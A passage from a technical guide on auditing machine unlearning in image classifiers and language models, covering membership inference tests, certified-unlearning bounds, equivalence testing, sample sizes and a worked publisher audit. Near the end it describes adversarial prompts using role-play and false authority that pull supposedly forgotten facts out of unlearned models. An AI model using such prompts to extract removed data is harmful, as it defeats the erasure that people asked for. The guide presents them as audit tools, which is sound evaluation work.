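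The privacy results depended more on which records were tested than on which test was used. The figures above are for images that an earlier attack had identified as strongly memorised, unlearned together with an equal number of weakly memorised ones. Against Scrub, at an FPR of 1%, U-LiRA caught 1.1% of random images from one class and 8.6% of the strongly memorised ones. RULI caught 11.8% of the strongly memorised images. Against ℓ1-Sparse, U-LiRA caught slightly more than RULI. A random sample of the publisher's articles could therefore miss the few that the model has memorised most strongly.

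Comparing the same images across models also showed that unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set, the images the models were meant to keep. On strongly memorised images in this set, the retrained model was 96% accurate, while the four unlearned models averaged 65%. The unlearned models' accuracy on the whole retain set fell only from almost 100% to between 94% and 98%.

RULI also works on small language models. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small and the 70-million-parameter Pythia on Wikipedia text, then unlearned sequences of seven words or word pieces. When they used an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the privacy test detected up to 54% of the sequences at an FPR of 1%. They deliberately trained the models to memorise these sequences, so the figure may be much lower for ordinary training text.

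### Lower bounds on ε

*Certified unlearning* methods come with a mathematical guarantee that limits how much test results can differ between the unlearned model and a reference model that never used the forget set. In its strictest form, any test outcome is at most e^ε times as likely with either model as with the other. With ε = 0, no test can distinguish the two. With ε = 1, a particular result could be up to about 2.7 times as likely with one as with the other.

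Some certified unlearning methods add noise in proportion to a bound on how far the unlearned model's parameters can be from a retrained model's. Guo and Cao argue that removing records clustered by user or topic, rather than random records, loosens this bound, so the method has to add more noise and the model becomes less accurate.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) introduced a way to test such a guarantee by experiment. The auditor divides a pool of records into batches and randomly chooses half of them. The developer trains a model on the chosen batches and the retain set, then unlearns the chosen batches. The auditor sees only the unlearned model and guesses which batches the developer trained on, with the option to skip uncertain ones. Because the auditor chose the batches at random, differences in topic or date cannot favour the right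 answer on average.

The simplest case has two batches, one of which the model trained on and unlearned. If each possible unlearned model is within ε of the reference, the two are within 2ε of each other, so the auditor can be right with a probability of at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). Rearranging gives a lower bound for an auditor who is right a share p of the time:

ε ≥ ½ × ln(p/(1 − p))

An auditor who is right 90% of the time shows that ε is at least 1.1, before allowing for chance. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show, with 95% confidence, only that ε is at least 1.7, so a larger bound needs many batches in each run.

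Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-100 with 4,500 single-image batches and 3,000 guesses per run. When the forget set was a random sample, the lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent, 81.5 for further training on the retain set, and 142.5 for a method whose published guarantee assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley. Neural networks don't have such a loss, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

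These numbers are very large (e^79.5 has 35 digits), but they describe thousands of images together. The auditor needs to get only about 66% of the 3,000 guesses right to obtain a bound of 79.5 under the study's formula. This is strong evidence that the procedure leaves traces of the set, but it doesn't show that anyone could identify a particular image with near certainty.

A low bound is much weaker evidence, so an auditor can use this test to disprove a developer's claim but not to confirm it. For a certified method called model clipping, the audit gave a bound of about zero even when the researchers set ε to 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. The method may remove records better than its guarantee requires, or the test may be too weak to detect what remains. On simpler models with convex losses, the bounds were closer to the guaranteed values.

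### Tests that need no retraining

Two methods from 2026 use only the unlearned model and two reference sets, one of records it certainly trained on and one of records it certainly didn't. They test which set the forget set more closely resembles. Because this compares different records, a distribution shift can again affect the result.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, start from the idea that a model's responses to the records that shaped it are related to one another. They split the forget set randomly into two halves and measure the statistical dependence between the model's internal responses to each half, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. They shuffle one half 200 times to get a range of values, then repeat the procedure for both reference sets. The forget set passes if its range is closer to that of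 the unseen records than to that of the other reference set.

On CIFAR-10, they removed a random 10% of the training images and tested 100 samples of 1,000 images from the forget set:

| Model | Samples judged unseen | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94% ± 5 | 93.3% |
| Random labels | 83% ± 10 | 98.6% |
| SalUn | 52% ± 23 | 98.5% |
| Unroll | 4% ± 4 | 99.2% |

The dependence test reveals a difference between the four models that a standard membership attack missed, since the attack's success rate was about 0.3 on all of them. But the random-label method, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, does well on the dependence test even though its model still classifies the forgotten images far more accurately than a retrained model does. Either the test misses some of what the model remembers, or the accuracy reflects something else. The 83% alone would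 give an auditor no reason to investigate.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the forget set is a random part of the training data. Their statistic also depends on how varied the responses are, so 500 articles about one court case could differ from both reference sets for reasons unrelated to training. The two reference sets must also be distinguishable from each other, and in one experiment a random pair wasn't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that general deterioration of the model may register as successful unlearning.

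*Statistical membership inference*, which Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SMI*, treats the forget set's responses as a mixture of typical member responses and typical non-member responses. It estimates the non-member share, ρ. In the simplest version, with one average score per set,

ρ = (member average − forget-set average) / (member average − non-member average)

If members average 1, non-members 0 and the forget set 0.25, ρ is 75%. That could mean the model has completely forgotten three quarters of the records, or that it retains a quarter of its memory of every record. It could also mean the model has forgotten everything and the forget set is easier to predict by 0.25. If the set were harder by 0.25 and the model retained a quarter of its memory, the set would average 0 and ρ would be 100%. Sun and colleagues use many internal features instead of one score, but they must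 also assume that the forget set would look like the chosen non-members if the model had never trained on it.

Even with random forget sets, the estimate falls short of 100% after retraining. The better of the two versions gave between 90% and 94% for retrained image classifiers, and the other gave between 80% and 91%. On one CIFAR-100 classifier, the better version gave 90% for retraining, 76% for Scrub and 63% for training further on the retain set. An auditor who compared Scrub with 100% instead of with the retrained model would put it 24 points short of complete removal instead of 14.

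Sun and colleagues suggest testing the method on test data before the audit. If the auditor has unseen records of the same kind as the forget set, the method should give about 100% for them, and any shortfall shows the size of the error. They also report that the method fails when someone forges unlearning with specially altered inputs, producing values of ρ far above the possible maximum. A version that limits ρ to between 0 and 100% could hide this failure, and could also make over-forgetting look like complete removal.

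They also argue that membership attacks are bound to be biased in unlearning audits, because an unlearned record differs from one the model was never trained on. But they prove only that an upper limit on the attack's error rises with this difference, which allows a larger error without showing that one must occur. RULI's privacy test avoids much of the problem by including unlearned records among the examples it learns from.

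### Cost, random seeds and frontier models

Sun and colleagues took about 41 minutes to train one shadow model for CIFAR-100, while a full run of their slower version took about four seconds. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 images with RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training a single model, and testing them with U-LiRA takes 270 times as much. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used six batches in their audits of model clipping, and there are 20 ways to choose three of the six. They did 50 calibration runs for each choice and 100 test runs, for a total of 1,100 runs for each setting.

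Using a single retrained model takes less compute, but adding records can't remove the variation between training runs. Retraining with another random seed gives a somewhat different gap between the forget and hold-out sets. Suppose this gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 among retrained models and also among unlearned ones. The difference between one model of each kind then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a measured residual memory of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Averaging over five retrained models would reduce the standard deviation to 0.11. Reusing the starting parameters and data order may reduce it further, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues fixed both in their audits.

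The unlearning procedure also adds variation, such as SalUn's spread of 23 points. A developer could make a procedure look more reliable than it is by running it several times and submitting the best result, so the auditor should ask how many runs there were.

These repeated-training methods are unrealistic for the full training of a frontier model. Naderloui and colleagues say even per-record tests may be impractical for large language models. Retraining can still be feasible if the forget set entered training late. If the publisher's articles were only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model without them. If they first appeared near the end of pretraining, the developer can resume training without them from a checkpoint saved before then, much as Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining.

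If the articles were spread throughout pretraining, the developer can run the experiment only on smaller models. The experiment can show whether an unlearning procedure damages related articles or leaves obvious traces. But larger models tend to memorise more, so success on a small model is weak evidence that the procedure would also work on the large one.

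## Decide how much data is needed and state the finding

An audit may fail to detect the forget set because the model has forgotten the records or because the test is too weak to pick up what remains. The benchmark of fictitious authors described earlier does not distinguish between the two. Its *Forget Quality* score is the p-value from a test of whether an unlearned model and a retrained one respond differently to the forget set. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the score, treats a high p-value as evidence of strong forgetting. But a high p-value only means that the data do not clearly show a difference, and with few records they seldom will. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that the score measures how detectable a difference is, not how large. Every method in its comparison scored worse when the forget set grew from 40 question-and-answer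 pairs to 200, although larger sets may also be harder to unlearn.

Some tests use too few facts for any model to fail. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared each model's loss on four forgotten facts with its loss on four facts it had never learned. Ranking the eight losses can arrange the two groups in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With up to 20 unlearned models in each comparison, the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of 0.0025, and none of the 820 unlearned models failed. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and 498 of the same models failed.

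### Try the test on models with a known history

Before judging the unlearned model, the auditor should run two controls, as in the earlier fixed-data audit. The test must flag the original model and must not flag the retrained one.

With 16 never-learned facts, Yang and Yeung's test passed both controls, rejecting the original model in all 45 combinations of model and random seed and accepting the retrained model in 44. Yang and Yeung had also set fixed limits on damage to other knowledge, and only three of the 820 unlearned models met every requirement. This is weak evidence against unlearning, because the retrained model met every requirement in only one of the 45 combinations. Even the original model, which had unlearned nothing, usually failed the limit on facts it was supposed to keep. *RULER* (2026) avoids this problem with the limits by using independently retrained models to check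 that retraining can reach the score it treats as complete forgetting.

The retrained model can also expose a distribution shift. On the fictitious authors, Yang and Yeung's test rejected every unlearned model. The retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forget set and about 8 on newly written questions. Its loss on the forget set was lower because it could partly infer those answers from the style of the other answers. A model would therefore have failed a comparison with the new questions even if the removal had been complete.

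*OpenUnlearning* used the same kind of control to check 12 metrics. Its test bed has 60 versions of a small Llama model. Half were trained on facts about 20 of the fictitious authors, sometimes reworded or turned into biographies. The other half were trained on wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities. A metric's *faithfulness* is the AUC with which it separates the two groups.

The check also tests robustness, using unlearned models that passed the metric and were still useful. One intervention rounds the model's parameters to 4 bits (*quantization*), which should not bring back forgotten knowledge. The other trains the model briefly on the forget set (*relearning*), which should not restore the knowledge faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it. A score of 1 is best in every column.

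| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How short an opening the model needs to complete the answer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for the right answer over a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
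| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, using paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap after a prompt that presses for an answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership, compressed size | Loss relative to the text's compressed size | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
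| Membership, Min-K% | Least probable tokens | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership, loss | Average loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership, Min-K%++ | A variant of Min-K% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Three of the four membership tests are among the most faithful metrics, but all four do badly after quantization. An auditor should test the version of the model that the developer deploys, since rounding the parameters can bring the membership signal back.

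The robustness scores also have a weakness. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which extends the check to 20 metrics, notes that quantization can make a model write worse. Worse writing lowers ROUGE regardless of what the model knows, and the drop improves the robustness score. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since applied the same two criteria to models that handle images as well as text.

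High faithfulness does not protect against a distribution shift either. All 60 models are tested on the same records, so a shift can move both groups' scores together. If every model without the knowledge had a membership AUC of 0.64 and every model with it had 0.76, the metric would separate the groups perfectly, but an auditor who compared the scores with 0.5 would still fail every model without the knowledge.

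### Count the records

When two sets of n independent records have the same score distribution, the variance of the AUC is (2n + 1)/(12n²), so

standard error ≈ 1/√(6n)

For 500 records in each set, this gives the 0.018 used earlier, so an AUC anywhere from 0.46 to 0.54 is compatible with chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given AUC at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

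n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (6 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

records in each set. The second column below gives the corresponding residual memory in standard deviations, assuming matched sets.

| AUC to detect | Residual memory | Records per set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 130 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 520 |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 3,270 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 13,080 |

Many removal requests cover too few records to meet these requirements. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.527 on documents that the model had seen once. Detecting that signal would take about 1,800 records per set, even before any unlearning. With 500 articles, the test would miss the signal about two times in three, so the audit would probably fail its first control.

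A larger hold-out set reduces the standard error, but never below 0.013 if the forget set has 500 records. TPR at low FPR is even less precise, because with 900 hold-out records, only nine determine the threshold for an FPR of 1%. These figures are for independent records, so excerpts from the same article don't count separately.

### Fix a tolerance before testing

With *equivalence testing*, an auditor can show that any residual memory is smaller than a tolerance chosen beforehand, though no sample can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the common version, which consists of two one-sided tests. In a removal audit, one is used to rule out that the unlearned model's AUC exceeds the retrained model's by more than the tolerance. The other is used to rule out a shortfall of more than the tolerance, which would indicate over-forgetting.

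If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the two models are equivalent within the tolerance. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two limits. An interval that crosses a limit does not establish equivalence.

Under the stricter standard, only 28% of the 322 models that passed Yang and Yeung's test for residual knowledge were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung based the tolerance for equivalence on how much the loss on the same facts varied between independently retrained models.

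Retraining noise should set the minimum tolerance, because an audit can't reasonably require a closer match than retraining itself achieves, but it is a poor guide to the maximum. Yang and Yeung's tolerance ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 in units of loss, depending on the model family, and 29 of the 38 models that met all their revised criteria came from the family with the noisiest retraining. When they applied the strictest tolerance to every family, only four models passed. The harm that a residue could cause should set the maximum. If retraining noise exceeds that maximum, the auditor should return no verdict, as Yang and Yeung's procedure did in 30 of its 45 combinations.

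A tolerance also prevents the opposite error. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that, with enough data, a sensitive test will reject even a model that the developer correctly retrained with different settings. The paper instead proposes testing whether the unlearned model is close to the retrained one relative to its distance from the original. The simplest form of this rule would pass a model that kept 40% of its memory, so it is too lenient for most erasure requests.

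A finding of equivalence is useful only if the models are compared with the right reference. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared three variants of an unlearning method on CIFAR-10 and found them statistically equivalent. But an observer could recover more of the forgotten class from the internal representations of all three than from those of a retrained model, by about 52 percentage points on the paper's measure.

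### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. A publisher asks a developer to remove 1,200 articles that the developer used only in fine-tuning. The auditor first builds a hold-out set from articles published after the fine-tuning. A blind classifier separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.78, and a membership test on the unlearned model gives 0.71.

These results support no finding. As Meeus and colleagues argue, a shift this strong means the score of 0.71 can't be attributed to memory alone. Scoring below the blind score of 0.78 also doesn't show that the model has forgotten the data.

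The publisher then finds unseen articles from the same years, which the developer's crawler had missed. Matching leaves 900 articles in each set. Before querying any model again, the auditor sets a tolerance of ±0.03 for the AUC difference between the unlearned and retrained models.

| Test on the matched sets | AUC |
|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 0.51 |
| Original model | 0.70 |
| Unlearned model | 0.56 |
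| Retrained model | 0.50 |

Both controls give the correct result. With 900 records per set, the standard error is 0.0136, so the blind result is less than one standard error from chance and the unlearned model's result is more than four.

The finding depends on the difference in AUC between the unlearned and retrained models, which is 0.06. If the two AUCs came from separate records, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.0136, or 0.019, and the 90% interval would run from 0.028 to 0.092, starting just below the tolerance of 0.03. But both models scored the same 1,800 articles, and an unusually predictable article tends to score high in both. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.009 and the interval becomes 0.046 to 0.074. This whole interval is above the tolerance, which indicates residual memory beyond it.

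The auditor can estimate that correlation from the data with DeLong's test, described in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. The auditor can also use the bootstrap in the statistics package *pROC*, which by default redraws the records at random 2,000 times and recomputes both AUCs each time. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the required sample by 68% for continuous scores. They assumed a baseline AUC of 0.80, so the reduction may differ somewhat for AUCs near chance.

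The two articles in a matched pair tend to have similar scores, so the bootstrap should resample whole pairs. If the auditor compares both market reports and features with the same hold-out set, an unlucky draw of hold-out articles will distort both results in the same direction. Agreement between the two results is then weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

These intervals don't include variation between training runs. In this example, the developer retrains four more times with different random seeds and gets AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, so retraining noise probably doesn't explain the 0.06.

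The AUCs of 0.70 and 0.56 correspond to gaps of 0.74 and 0.21 standard deviations between the score distributions, so unlearning removed roughly 70% of the average membership signal. The auditor could report, "On 900 of the 1,200 articles, the unlearned model retains a membership signal above the agreed tolerance. The result applies to the articles as a group and does not identify which ones the model remembers."

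Suppose the developer tries again and the AUC falls to 0.51. With the same correlation, the interval for the difference is −0.004 to 0.024, which lies within the tolerance, so the model passes. With only 100 articles per set, the same AUC would give an interval from −0.03 to 0.05, and the audit would be inconclusive.

### From results to a verdict

The table applies only if the test clearly flagged the original model. "Above", "below" and "within" refer to the whole confidence interval for the difference between the unlearned and retrained models.

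| Blind baseline | Unlearned model | Retrained model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 0.5 | Any result | Not available | No finding. Find a better hold-out set. |
| Well above 0.5 | Differs from retrained beyond the tolerance | Any result | Possible residual memory or over-forgetting. Check whether unlearning affected the two sets differently. |
| Near 0.5 | Above the tolerance | Near 0.5 | Residual memory |
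| Near 0.5 | Within the tolerance | Near 0.5 | No residual memory above the tolerance |
| Near 0.5 | Interval crosses a limit | Near 0.5 | Inconclusive. Collect more records. |
| Near 0.5 | Below the tolerance | Near 0.5 | Over-forgetting |
| Near 0.5 | Any result | Clearly different from 0.5 | The blind baseline probably missed a shift. Investigate it first. |
| Near 0.5 | Clearly above 0.5 | Not available | Some evidence of residual memory, though a shift could explain it |
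| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Not available | No memory detected, but no proof of removal |

A group result within the tolerance can still conceal a few well-remembered records, which only the per-record tests described earlier are likely to find.

The audit report should disclose:

- how many records the request covered, and how many the audit dropped and why
- the source of the hold-out records, and the attributes and classifiers in the blind baseline
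- the AUC and TPR at low FPR of every model, with intervals and the direction of the score
- the tolerance, the reason for it, and when the auditor set it
- every hold-out set, membership test and unlearning run that anyone tried, including the discarded ones
- the exact model version, and the languages and types of prompt tested

### Membership and accessible knowledge

A membership test checks for traces of training on particular records, but the person who requested removal may care more about whether anyone can get the information out of the model. A model retrained without one publisher's articles may still give detailed answers about a court case because it trained on other publishers' coverage. A model can also pass a sound membership test and still reveal the information when someone asks in another way.

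Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call the different ways of reaching the same information *access paths*. They tested one access path, language. Using a translated version of the fictitious-author benchmark, they made Llama 3 unlearn a tenth of the authors in one language and measured Forget Quality in other languages. A score above 0.1 counts as a pass.

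| Language of the questions | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

An auditor who tested only in English would have passed the first model, which fails in native-script Hindi. The experiment is good evidence that a result in one language does not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that the facts remain accessible, because a low Forget Quality only means that the model differs from a retrained one. General damage can also cause that difference, and the model's utility score in native-script Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28 after unlearning in English.

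*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) checked the answers themselves for leaked information. Ordinary questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, so language is not always the weak point. A second model wrote adversarial prompts that used role-play, false authority or multiple choice, and revised the ones that failed. With these prompts, 72.8% to 84.3% of responses leaked information across four unlearning methods, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model, although several of the methods had a Forget Quality above 0.91.

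These rates depend on another language model's judgement of what counts as a leak, which matched a human check in only seven of ten cases. Multiple-choice prompts also show the right answer among the options, so a model that never learned the answer will sometimes guess it. Running the same attacks on a retrained model would show how much of the leakage comes from guessing.

The strongest evidence comes from Yang and Yeung, who compared their unlearned models with retrained ones. They selected unlearned models that matched retraining on the wordings used in training and unlearning. On reworded versions of the forgotten facts, these models' loss was on average 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts. In another experiment, Yang and Yeung left a model's knowledge intact and lowered its scores for the tokens in the answers it was meant to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, that model passed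 every test that used only its outputs. They expect relearning to detect this, because such a model would recover the answers almost at once.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reasonably concludes from similar failures that tests of a model's outputs are useful for measuring what outsiders can see, but shouldn't be the only sign of success when the aim is to remove the data's influence.

Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing. The first uses the original questions, the second uses paraphrases, translations and other formats, and the third uses deliberate attacks, including relearning. They add that passing all three does not certify deletion, because no audit can try every way of recovering the information. For the publisher's articles, the auditor should also ask a retrained model the same questions at each level, since it may have learned the answers from other coverage.
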